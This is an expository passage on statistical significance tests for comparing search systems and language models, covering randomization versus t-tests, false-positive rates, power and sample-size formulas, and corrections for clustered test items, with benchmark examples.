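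Some of the simulated pairs can't have been exchangeable, though. Urbano and colleagues also tried the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the size of each score difference with its rank. Both are valid if the differences are symmetric about zero. On AP, both gave too many false positives, and more topics made this worse, as would happen if some of the differences had a mean of zero but were not symmetric. The randomization test's false-positive rate stayed close to 5% and got closer with more topics, as the large-sample argument in the previous section predicts. The simulation therefore gives some support for using the randomization test when exchangeability fails mildly. But both systems in a pair always had the same distribution of scores, so the simulation did not cover pairs in which one system's scores vary more than the other's.

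To measure power, Urbano and colleagues adjusted the second system's distribution to raise its true mean by a fixed amount, from 0.01 to 0.10. The t-test and the randomization test had almost the same power. The bootstrap-shift test detected slightly more differences, especially with few topics, but one would expect this from a test with too low a threshold. The sign test detected the fewest.

Small true differences were hard for any test to detect. With AP, 50 topics and a true difference of 0.01, only 9.47% of the t-tests were significant. In 0.69% of all comparisons, the test significantly favoured the worse system, so about 7% of the significant results were in the wrong direction. Results were similar for P@10. Errors of this kind would mislead a researcher as badly as false positives, though they don't count as false positives because the systems really do differ.

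Urbano and colleagues recommend the t-test for comparing means and the randomization test for other statistics. They advise against the bootstrap-shift, Wilcoxon and sign tests.

### One search system run twice

Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2019), in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusions with a different simulation. They used 268 systems from five years of TREC. For each system and query, they fitted one distribution to the system's scores for relevant documents and another to its scores for irrelevant ones. They then drew 1,000 simulated documents from this model, ranked them by score and computed the average precision. A second draw from the same model gave a second result for the same query, so the null hypothesis was true.

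In 1,000 simulated comparisons per system, with 10 to 50 queries, the randomization and Wilcoxon tests had false-positive rates close to 5% at the 5% level. The t-test, sign test and bootstrap test had rates below 5%, especially with few queries, and the bootstrap test had the lowest rates.

The results for the randomization and Wilcoxon tests follow from the design, because two draws from one model are exchangeable and both tests are therefore valid whatever the data look like. The sign test's rate is low because, with 50 queries, significance at the 5% level requires a split of at least 33 to 17, and a fair coin gives a split that uneven only 3.3% of the time.

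The t-test and the bootstrap were probably cautious because a few queries dominate the result. Average precision varies a lot between draws on some queries and hardly at all on others. In the extreme case where only one query has a non-zero difference, the paired t statistic is exactly 1 or −1, however large that difference is, so the result can't be significant. The bootstrap was most cautious on the two TREC datasets where the systems performed worst, which fits this explanation. On those datasets, many queries would have had scores near zero in both draws, so the result would have depended on the rest.

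Urbano and colleagues criticized this simulation for drawing new outputs instead of new topics. Its null hypothesis is that neither system has an advantage on any topic. But two different systems with equal means will usually each be better on some topics, so the choice of topics is a major source of random variation.

The objection is sound for most comparisons of search systems, which return the same results each time. The simulation is more relevant to language models that give varying answers to a fixed set of questions, but it covers only the case where the two models have the same chance of success on every question.

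Parapar and colleagues also found that the Wilcoxon and sign tests had more power than the t-test and the randomization test, which were similar. The bootstrap had the least power. To make one system better, the researchers raised the average score of its relevant documents by up to 30%. This improved results on most queries, but by very different amounts, and made some worse. The sign test ignores the size of each change and the Wilcoxon test uses only the rank of that size, so a few large changes affect these tests less than they affect a mean.

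They therefore recommend the Wilcoxon and sign tests. Differences were always symmetric under their null hypothesis, so they couldn't have seen the false positives that Urbano and colleagues found with asymmetric differences. A researcher who wants to compare means should give more weight to Urbano and colleagues' result. Both studies found that the t-test and the randomization test have similar power, and neither found a false-positive rate much above 5% for the t-test.

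### Heavy tails and small samples

Urbano and colleagues simulated sets of as few as 25 topics. Gao and colleagues simulated human ratings with as few as 20 items. They drew the score differences from a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which occasionally produces very large values, and from less extreme distributions. They ran 10,000 trials for each setting, with one-sided tests at the 5% level and 1,000 shuffles per randomization test.

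They compared the randomization test with a paired Z-test, which is the paired t-test with a threshold from the normal curve. With 20 items, it requires a statistic of 1.645 instead of the t-test's 1.729. With human ratings alone, the randomization test's false-positive rate stayed very close to 5%, while the Z-test's peaked at 5.9%. For normal data with 20 items, the lower threshold would give a rate of 5.8%, so the excess may not be due to heavy tails at all. They did not include the t-test, which would avoid the threshold error.

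The Z-test had a much bigger problem when Gao and colleagues added automatic scores to reduce the number of human ratings needed. People rate $L$ items and an automatic metric scores all of them, including another 800 that no one has rated. If $\bar d_L$ is the mean human score difference on the rated items, and $\bar f_L$ and $\bar f_U$ are the mean automatic score differences on the rated and unrated items, the combined estimate is

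$$\hat\delta = \bar d_L - \hat\lambda\,(\bar f_L - \bar f_U)$$

The second term corrects for rated items that happen to favour one system more than the rest do. The weight $\hat\lambda$ depends on how closely the automatic and human differences vary together, which the researcher has to estimate from the rated items. The results with 20 rated items were:

| Correlation between human and automatic differences | Distribution of differences | Z-test | Z-test with true variances | Randomization test |
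|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Very heavy tails | 8.8% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | Slightly heavy tails | 6.9% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.3 | Normal | 7.2% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | Very heavy tails | 12.3% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | Slightly heavy tails | 11.4% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 0.7 | Normal | 10.4% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The Z-test's false-positive rate was already 10.4% with normal data and rose to 12.3% with very heavy tails. When Gao and colleagues gave the test the true variances and covariance, the excess disappeared, and the test was slightly too cautious with very heavy tails. The main problem is therefore that the test estimates these quantities from 20 items. For example, if the rated items happen to have unusually spread-out automatic scores, the estimated covariance will tend to be too large. The formula then subtracts too much from the variance, which makes the standard error too small.

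The randomization test avoids this by recalculating $\hat\lambda$ and the combined estimate in every shuffle, so the shuffled values include the extra uncertainty. The automatic differences also need to be centred on zero before shuffling. Otherwise, an automatic metric that favours one system can make the test reject the null hypothesis far too rarely.

Gao and colleagues chose symmetric differences so that the null hypotheses of both tests would be true. This suits the randomization test, which is exact under symmetry when it uses human ratings alone. The simulation shows that the Z-test can fail in small samples where the randomization test works, but it doesn't show how either test behaves when the differences are skewed.

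Gao and colleagues found that the Z-test detected more differences than the randomization test on real translation ratings, particularly when few items had ratings. At least part of this advantage must come from the Z-test's lower threshold.

### Right-or-wrong answers

Many language-model benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong. For these, the coin-toss calculation gives the exact false-positive rate without a simulation. For each possible number of disagreements, we find the smallest lead that is significant under each test and calculate how often a fair coin would produce a lead at least that large. We then average these rates, weighting each by the binomial probability of that number of disagreements.

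| Questions | Average share with disagreement | Paired t-test | Exact randomization test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 16% | 4.9% | 2.8% |

The tests are two-sided at the 5% level. In both cases, the t-test's overall false-positive rate is close to 5%. The randomization test's rate is much lower, because it can't exceed 5% for any number of disagreements and often can't get close to it. The randomization test can't reach significance with fewer than six disagreements, and 43% of the 30-question test sets have five or fewer.

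With 30 questions, the t-test's false-positive rate is about right on average, but it is too high for some numbers of disagreements and too low for others. These errors are larger than in the earlier 100-question example. If the models disagree on exactly four questions, the test calls a 4–0 split in either direction significant, and a fair coin gives such a split 12.5% of the time. With seven disagreements, the test requires a 7–0 split in either direction, which has a probability of only 1.6%. So a researcher who gets a significant t-test from only a few disagreements shouldn't take the p-value literally.

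Simulations suggest that the normal approximation works well on larger benchmarks. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, compare many models at once by dividing each mean score difference by its paired standard error, as the t-test does. They raise the threshold for this ratio to keep the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive across all comparisons, to 5%. In 2,000 simulated benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers and equally good models, that rate was 4.3%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. In a separate simulation of 1,000 benchmarks, each with six models and 2,365 questions, it was 5.1%.

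### Shuffling the labels on real benchmarks

Simulated scores may lack some awkward feature of real ones, so a researcher can instead keep the real scores and make the null hypothesis true by shuffling the models' names within each question. For example, on one question, model A's score might go to model C, C's to B and B's to A. After shuffling, no model has a real advantage, so any significant difference is a false positive.

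Li and Ni did this with four multiple-choice benchmarks of 2,365 questions each. They had scores for 15 models on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and for 11 models on each of the other three. They made 200 shuffled versions of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Pairs of models | Shuffled versions with at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 105 | 6.5% |
| HellaSwag | 55 | 6.0% |
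| MMLU | 55 | 7.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 55 | 5.0% |

All four rates are consistent with 5%, given their standard errors of 1.5 to 1.8 points. This is a fairly demanding check of the normal approximation, because the threshold on ARC-Easy was 3.5 standard errors, far into the tail. The shuffled data also keep the real mixture of easy and hard questions.

But shuffling makes the systems exchangeable, so it can't measure the false-positive rate when equally good systems are not exchangeable. In the previous section's skewed example, both tests give false positives about 35% of the time with 10 items, although the two systems have equal means. If a researcher shuffled the labels, wins and losses of each size would become equally likely, and the measured false-positive rate would be only about 1% for the t-test and at most 5% for the randomization test. The researcher would wrongly conclude that both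 tests were safe to use on the original data.

Comparing a model with itself also measures false positives on real data, since a model can't be better than itself. Li and Ni scored each model on 16 versions of the prompt, which combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options, both with and without two solved examples. They then compared each model's scores on half of the versions with its scores on the other half. When they averaged the results with and without solved examples, the procedure produced a winner in 18.7% of these comparisons. Requiring the same winner in both settings reduced this to 3.6%.

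The 18.7% figure is not a fair measure of the test's false-positive rate, because the null hypothesis was not quite true. Changing the wording or the order of the options can change a model's accuracy, and the test may correctly detect that difference. False winners were more common for models whose accuracy varied more between versions. Adding more questions wouldn't help, because it would only make the effect of the prompts easier to detect. A fair comparison of two models should use the same prompts for both.

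## Power and agreement between the tests

A common view is that the randomization test performs as well as the t-test when scores are normally distributed and better when they are not. Smucker and colleagues cite a 1995 textbook by Cohen that takes this view. Zhu and colleagues built a similar rule into NLPStatTest, a toolkit that recommends the t-test if the score differences pass a normality test and other tests if they don't.

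Theory supports the claim about normal scores. The claim about other scores is true in some small samples but false when answers are scored only as right or wrong. On large test sets, the tests have almost the same power however the scores are distributed.

### Power on large test sets

Hoeffding (1952), in *The Large-Sample Power of Tests Based on Permutations of Observations*, proved that under general conditions such tests become as powerful as the corresponding standard tests as the sample grows. The lecture notes *Randomization Tests* work through the case of sign flips. Suppose the score differences are normal and the true gap between the systems is $k$ standard errors. On a large test set, a one-sided test at the 5% level then has a power of

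$$1 - \Phi(1.645 - k)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A true gap of 2.49 standard errors, for example, gives 80% power. The formula is the same for both tests because the randomization test's threshold, the 95th percentile of the shuffled gaps, settles at 1.645 standard errors, which is also where the t-test's threshold settles.

Two tests can be equally powerful in this sense even if one needs extra items to match the other's power. The number of extra items, called the deficiency, can even keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the test set. *Asymptotic Expansions for the Power of Distributionfree Tests in the One-Sample Problem* (Albers, Bickel and van Zwet, 1974) shows that for normal data, the deficiency of the randomization test relative to the t-test tends to zero as the test set grows.

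The earlier large-sample argument shows that the two thresholds converge as the test set grows, even when the scores aren't normal. Since both tests rank the shuffles in the same order, one can be more powerful only if its threshold is lower. The randomization test can therefore be more powerful than the t-test only on a test set small enough for the thresholds to differ.

### Right-or-wrong answers

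The t-test has slightly more power than the randomization test on right-or-wrong scores, even though such scores are far from normally distributed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated comparisons on 500 questions, setting the true gap so that a large-sample formula predicted 80% power. The large-sample version of McNemar's test, which is almost identical to the paired t-test for small gaps, had a median power of 79%. The exact version, which uses coin-toss probabilities and gives the same p-value as the randomization test on such data, had 76%. In the worst setting, its power was 10 points below the target, compared with 5 for the large-sample version.

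This fits the false-positive rates in the previous section, where the randomization test's rate was often well below 5% and the t-test's rate exceeded 5% for some numbers of disagreements.

The difference occasionally changes whether a result is significant. Kotawala compared two open models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, where their accuracies differed by 0.46 percentage points. The large-sample p-value was 0.049 and the exact one was 0.054. Only the first is significant under a strict 5% rule, although the two values are too close to justify opposite conclusions.

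### P-values for real search systems

Smucker and colleagues reasoned that if two tests nearly always give the same p-value, a researcher has little reason to care which one to use. They compared every pair of systems submitted to the same year of TREC, across five years with 50 search topics each, for a total of 18,820 pairs. They scored the systems by average precision and used 100,000 shuffles for each randomization test.

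They then dropped 6,834 pairs for which every test gave a p-value below 0.0001, since the difference between those systems would be obvious without a test. For the other 11,986 pairs, they measured the disagreement between two tests as the root mean square difference between their p-values.

| Compared with the randomization test | Typical difference in p-value | P-value in one example |
|---|---|---|
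| Randomization test | – | 0.0138 |
| Paired t-test | 0.007 | 0.0153 |
| Bootstrap-shift test | 0.011 | 0.0107 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 0.153 | 0.0560 |
| Sign test | 0.256 | 0.3222 |

In one example, two systems had mean scores of 0.258 and 0.206. The system with the higher mean did better on only 29 of the 50 topics, so the sign test gave little evidence of a difference. Its mean was higher because of the size of its wins, which the sign test ignores. Smucker and colleagues therefore advised against using the Wilcoxon and sign tests to test for a difference in means.

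The typical difference of 0.007 is for p-values up to 1, most of them far from a significance threshold. Smucker and colleagues also examined 2,868 pairs for which the randomization test, the t-test or the bootstrap gave a p-value between 0.01 and 0.1. The typical difference among these three tests was 0.006, so if one gives 0.050, another might give 0.044 or 0.056.

Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2009), in *Agreement Among Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with random subsets of the topics. The table shows the typical difference between the randomization test and the t-test.

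| Number of topics | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with p-values of at least 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.037 |
| Pairs with p-values between 0.0001 and 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.027 |

With ten topics, a difference of 0.027 between the two tests' p-values is enough to change many conclusions at the 5% level. When the t-test gave a p-value below 0.1, the randomization test tended to give a smaller one. Smucker and colleagues still considered the t-test suitable for comparing means on small topic sets, and recommended the randomization test for other statistics.

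### Why agreement isn't validity

These comparisons show that the choice between the two tests rarely matters with 50 topics, but they don't measure either test's error rate. Smucker and colleagues called a test "valid" if it gives close to the theoretical p-value for its own test statistic and null hypothesis. Such a test can still mislead a researcher who is interested in a different statistic or hypothesis.

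The tests also share most of their weaknesses. Both had a false-positive rate of about 35% in the earlier example of skewed differences with equal means. Both also treat items as independent. If someone entered each of the 50 topics twice, the p-values of 0.0138 and 0.0153 would both fall below 0.001, and the tests would still agree. Using the randomization test to check the t-test, as Fisher suggested, can reveal problems with the assumption of normality, but not with assumptions that both tests make.

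Disagreement between the tests is more informative than agreement. Smucker and colleagues pass on Hull's suggestion to run several tests and, if the results disagree, look more closely at the experiment and at each test's assumptions. This is good advice provided that the researcher doesn't report only the smallest p-value, which would raise the false-positive rate.

### One very large difference

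Suppose system A beats system B by 1 point on nine items and by 30 points on a tenth. The mean difference is 3.9 and the standard error is 2.9, so $t = 1.34$ and the two-sided p-value is 0.21. In the randomization test, only the observed pattern of signs and its mirror image give a total as large as 39 in absolute value, so the p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.002.

The t-test's result looks odd, because A won every time. If the tenth difference is $x$ and the others are 1, the formula for $t$ simplifies to

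$$t = \frac{x+9}{x-1}$$

for any $x$ above 1, which falls as $x$ rises.

| Tenth difference | Mean difference | $t$ | t-test p-value | Randomization p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 0.000002 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.11 | 0.064 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 3.9 | 1.34 | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| 300 | 30.9 | 1.03 | 0.33 | 0.002 |

A larger win for A on the tenth item, $x$, weakens the t-test's evidence that A is better. It raises both the mean and the standard error, and as $x$ grows, both approach a tenth of $x$. In a normal population, a value as extreme as 30 would imply a wide spread on both sides, so the next item might well be a large loss for A. The randomization test holds the sizes fixed and randomizes only the signs. All ten signs are the same, which would have a probability of 2 in 1,024 if the signs were random.

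This probably explains why the randomization test tended to give smaller p-values with ten topics. It may also explain two odd pairs of systems that Smucker and colleagues found with 50 topics, where the randomization test gave p-values of about 0.07, the bootstrap about 0.1, and the t-test 0.17 and 0.22. For example, if two versions of a search system tie on 45 topics, and one version is ahead by 0.01 on four topics and by 0.10 on the last, the randomization test gives a p-value of 0.063, the bootstrap about 0.09, and the t-test 0.17.

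The smaller p-value is good evidence that A usually beats B, but the claim of interest is that A has the higher mean. In the ten-item example, 30 of the 39 points come from one item, so the mean depends heavily on how often such items occur and which system does better on them. Ten items give very little information about either. Suppose A wins by 1 point on 90% of items, wins by 30 on 5% and loses by 48 on the other 5%. The systems then have equal means, yet 19% of ten-item test sets would contain nine differences of +1 and one of +30. The randomization test would give a significant result in favour of A about 60% of the time, whenever the sample contained no 48-point loss. The t-test would do so about 35% of the time, which is also far too often.

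If large wins and losses were equally common, the randomization test would be valid and the t-test needlessly conservative. The researcher can't tell from ten numbers which case applies, but can inspect the item with the difference of 30. That difference might come from a scoring bug or an empty output, or the item might be of a kind that matters a great deal in use.

In NLPStatTest, Zhu and colleagues recommend testing the median instead of the mean when the differences are noticeably skewed. The median here is 1, and the large value does not affect it. But a researcher who reports a difference in means still needs a test of means, because the median test does not test that difference.

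### The smallest possible p-value

With $n$ untied items, the smallest possible p-value in a two-sided randomization test is $2/2^n$, so the test needs at least 6 untied items to reach the 5% level, 8 to reach the 1% level, and 11 to reach the 0.1% level.

These are the minimum sample sizes at which the test can reject at all, and sensible sample sizes are larger. With six items, A has to win every one, which happens only 53% of the time even if A wins 90% of items in the long run.

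The t-test has no such limit. If A leads by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 points on five items, $t$ is 20.4 and the p-value is 0.00003, while the randomization test gives 0.0625. The t-test's p-value is so much smaller because the test assumes normality. If the differences are normal, five values clustered this tightly around 1 would almost never occur with a true mean of zero. Without that assumption, we know only that A won five times out of five. A researcher comparing systems on five long documents has to decide whether to assume normality, because five differences are too few to check it.

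### How many items a comparison needs

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed gap has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero. Over repeated test sets, the observed gap exceeds the true gap minus 0.84 standard errors 80% of the time. A test therefore has 80% power when the true gap is $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors. The standard error is $\sigma_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the score differences, so detecting a true gap of $\delta$ requires

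$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

With right-or-wrong answers, $d^2$ is 1 when the systems disagree and 0 when they don't. If they disagree on a share $D$ of items, then $\sigma_d^2 = D - \delta^2$. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a gap of 2 percentage points between systems that disagree on 10% of items, so that only A is right on 6% and only B is right on 4%. The variance is $0.10 - 0.0004 = 0.0996$, and

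$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0996}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}950$$

| Items with disagreement | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,840 | 1,950 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 620 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,880 | 930 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed. The figures are for the t-test. On right-or-wrong answers, the randomization test requires A's lead in wins to be about one larger on average, which adds roughly $2/\delta$ items. For the 2-point gap, this adds about 100 items, for a total of about 2,050.

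In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) simulated the same case, a 2-point gap with 10% disagreement, and estimated power at about 25% with 500 items and nearly 80% with 2,000. The formula gives 29% and 81%. The exact coin-toss test would produce the slightly lower simulated figures.

Miller gives a version of the formula for language models whose answers vary. If model A answers each question $K_A$ times and model B answers it $K_B$ times, then

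$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the models' expected scores. The other two variances measure the randomness in each model's answers. In his example, Miller assumes that each model's expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the two models' expected scores have a correlation of 0.5, and that the answers have no randomness. He calculates that detecting a 3-point gap requires 969 questions, and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000.

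The calculation uses $\omega^2 = 1/9$, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727 questions. Marking a single answer to each question right or wrong would add 1/6 to the variance for each model, raising the requirement to about 3,630 questions. A test set of 1,000 questions is therefore enough to detect a 3-point gap only when the answers contain little randomness or the researcher averages many answers per question.

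Collecting several answers per question helps most when the number of questions is fixed. For 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the corrected variance, the gap falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

A researcher has to estimate the disagreement rate or $\sigma_d$ before running the test. Card and colleagues suggest using validation data, which are items set aside for checking systems during development. Among 144 systems for the question-answering task SQuAD 2.0, the agreement rates between pairs of systems on the validation set had a correlation above 0.99 with their agreement rates on the test set. The gap $\delta$ should be either one that would matter in practice or a realistic guess at the improvement. Calculating power from the observed gap after the test gives no information beyond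 the p-value. For instance, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%.

For corpus-level metrics, Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulating many test sets with the assumed gap, running the chosen test on each, and counting how often it detects the gap in the right direction. For BLEU, they modelled how much the gap changes when one sentence's translations are swapped between the two systems. They fitted the model to four comparisons of English–German systems and assumed that the effects of separate swaps add up, which was approximately true. A randomization test on 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 BLEU point.

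### Underpowered comparisons, in 2020 and since

Card and colleagues applied these methods to GLUE, then a popular set of language-understanding tasks. For each task, they estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing system that a test would detect with 80% power, and compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new best result.

| Task | Test items | Detectable gap (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
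|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (pronouns) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| MNLI (inference, matched set) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of 57 claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power. This figure is rough because most of the papers reported no significance test, so the researchers had to predict how often the systems agreed and how large the true improvements were. Human evaluations were often small too. In a survey of EMNLP 2019 papers, 69% of the experiments used 100 items or fewer.

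Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In the example with a 2-point gap and 500 items, the observed gap must be at least about 2.8 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true gap. Card and colleagues put the average exaggeration at a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.1 for 2,000 items.

Larger benchmarks have not removed the problem, because researchers now use them to compare models that are very close. Kotawala calculated how many questions would be needed to detect each observed gap with 80% power. Comparing five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in pairs on four tasks from the first Open LLM Leaderboard gave 40 comparisons, and the benchmark was too small in 11 of them. These were all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and 4 of the 10 with gaps between 2 and 5 points. On the second leaderboard's version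 of MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between models ranked next to each other in the top ten were too small to detect with 80% power. Similarly, Chandrahas found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in another public comparison were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Because Kotawala used the observed gaps, a gap passes only if it is at least 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. Some gaps that fail are therefore still significant at the 5% level, including the one between Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B under the large-sample test. The count of failing gaps is the number that miss this stricter standard, so it doesn't measure how many gaps are due to chance.

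The gap a test can detect depends on how strongly the two models' scores are correlated. On MMLU-Pro, the seventh and eighth models differed by 0.91 points, and the eighth and ninth by 0.86. Detecting the first gap takes about 4,600 questions and the second about 13,100, because the scores had a correlation of 0.90 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second.

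## When test items depend on one another

Most NLP test sets contain groups of related items. Translation sets consist of sentences from whole news articles, and reading-comprehension sets ask several questions about each passage. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, contains each problem in ten languages. Speech-recognition sets include many recordings of the same speaker, and benchmarks for AI agents often include several variants of one task. The differences between two systems' scores are correlated within such a group, or cluster, if one system handles some groups better than the other does.

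Every test in Yeh's 2000 paper, including the randomization test, assumes that test items are independent. Yeh noted that dependence does not change the expected difference between two systems but does change the chance of an unusual result, and wrote that working out the effect was "yet to be done". One of Yeh's examples, from earlier work by Church and Mercer, is that a content word that appears once in a text is much more likely to appear again. A system that mishandles the word can lose points on several sentences.

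### How much the variance grows

Suppose a test set has $n$ items in clusters of $m$. Each score difference has variance $\sigma_d^2$, any two differences in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, and different clusters are independent. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Each item contributes its own variance, $\sigma_d^2$, and a covariance of $\rho\sigma_d^2$ with each of the $m-1$ other items in its cluster, so

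$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma_d^2 + n(m-1)\rho\,\sigma_d^2\right] = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The paired t-test estimates only $\sigma_d^2/n$. The true variance is larger by the factor in square brackets, known as the design effect.

With 10 items per cluster and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, and the true standard error is $\sqrt{2.8} = 1.67$ times the estimate. The threshold for a nominal 5% test, 1.96 estimated standard errors, is then only 1.17 true standard errors, so the test's false-positive rate is 24%.

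| Items per cluster | Correlation | Design effect | False-positive rate of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 3.45 | 29% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 10.8 | 55% |

Adding more clusters of the same size doesn't help, because the design effect doesn't depend on $n$.

Flipping the sign of each item's difference separately leads to the same error. The variance of the shuffled mean is $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i d_i^2$, which leaves out the covariances because the random signs are independent. The randomization test therefore also has a false-positive rate of about 24% in this example.

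A corrected test has the right false-positive rate but less power than it would have with independent items. With a design effect of 2.8, 1,000 items provide about as much information as 357 independent ones. The earlier example that needed 1,950 independent items to detect a 2-point gap would need about 5,460. Adding clusters usually helps more than adding items to existing clusters. With a correlation of 0.2, doubling the number of passages halves the variance, but going from 10 questions per passage to an unlimited number reduces it by only 29%.

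### Correlated scores and correlated differences

The $\rho$ in the formula is the correlation between score differences, which can be very different from the correlation between one system's raw scores. Two made-up sets of variances for reading-comprehension questions illustrate this:

| | Passages vary in difficulty | Questions vary in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Passage difficulty, the same for both systems | 0.10 | 0 |
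| Question difficulty, the same for both systems | 0 | 0.10 |
| Each system's own strength on a passage | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Remaining noise for each system | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Correlation of raw scores within a passage | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Correlation of score differences within a passage | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Design effect for the comparison, 10 questions per passage | 1.8 | 4.0 |

When passages vary in difficulty, subtracting B's scores from A's removes most of what the questions on a passage have in common, so a researcher who looked only at raw scores would overestimate the dependence between questions. When the questions themselves vary in difficulty, subtraction removes variation that questions on the same passage don't share. The systems' relative strengths on each passage then account for a larger share of the remaining variation, and raw scores would lead the researcher to underestimate the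 dependence.

Miller found that accounting for clustering multiplied the standard error of a single model's score by 3.05 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, by 1.88 on MGSM and by 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading-comprehension set. If the clusters in each set were of equal size, these ratios would imply correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 between raw scores in the same cluster. The ratios are good evidence that clustering matters for a single model's score, but they don't show how much it inflates the standard error when two models are compared.

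### Swapping whole clusters

The approximate randomization test can account for clusters if the researcher swaps each cluster as a unit, as in the earlier example of swapping sentences instead of single responses. If $T_c$ is the total of the score differences in cluster $c$, the shuffled mean is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_c \epsilon_c T_c$ and its variance is $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c T_c^2$. Because $T_c$ is squared, this variance includes the products of differences within each cluster, which are left out when items are flipped separately.

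A program that flips the signs of item differences can run this test on cluster totals instead. For a corpus-level metric, the researcher adds up each system's stored counts within each cluster and swaps these sums between the two systems.

The clusters must be independent, and the two systems must be exchangeable on each cluster as a whole. Items within a cluster can depend on one another in any way.

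To reach a two-sided result at the 5% level, the test now needs at least six untied clusters rather than six untied items, even if each cluster contains hundreds of items. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for regression that works with as few as five clusters. But with only five clusters, a two-sided sign-flip test can reject only at a looser level, such as 10%.

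Economists have also studied when the method works without exact exchangeability. They estimate the effect separately in each cluster and flip the signs of the estimates. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) lists three conditions: the clusters are independent, none is negligibly small, and as the clusters grow, the errors in the estimates approach a distribution that flipping signs does not change. The last condition holds, for example, if dependence within each cluster is weak enough for the central limit theorem to apply. The theory suits a few very large clusters but is less useful for passages with ten questions each. With passages that small, a researcher who doubts exchangeability needs many of them, so that the central limit theorem applies to the passage totals.

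Clusters of unequal size don't invalidate the test if the systems are exchangeable, but they reduce its power. For clusters of sizes $m_c$, the design effect becomes

$$1 + \left(\frac{\sum_c m_c^2}{n} - 1\right)\rho$$

The squares give large clusters extra weight. If one article supplies half of the sentences in a test set, its coin toss has a large effect on every shuffled gap, no matter how many short articles supply the other half.

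### A worked case: FDE-Bench

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 136 software-deployment tasks, such as packaging an application or repairing a service that won't start. The tasks belong to 14 families, and those within a family share much of their structure. Each model attempted each task once and either resolved it or failed.

To compare two models, Ding and colleagues gave each family a random sign and recomputed the mean difference. They first sampled 20,000 random assignments, but 14 families have only $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ possible assignments, so they later used all of them.

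| Compared with Gemini-3.6-Flash | Tasks resolved | Sign assignments with a gap at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 72 | 24 | 0.0015 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 99 | 9,728 | 0.59 |

The 30-task lead over Flash-Lite is therefore significant, but the 3-task lead over Claude-Sonnet-5 is not.

All seven models failed the same ten tasks, so the two Gemini models in the Flash-Lite comparison can have disagreed on at most 78 tasks, split 54 to 24. Swapping single tasks would then have given a p-value of about 0.001, or lower if there were fewer disagreements. Grouping tasks by family makes the evidence somewhat weaker but doesn't change the conclusion.

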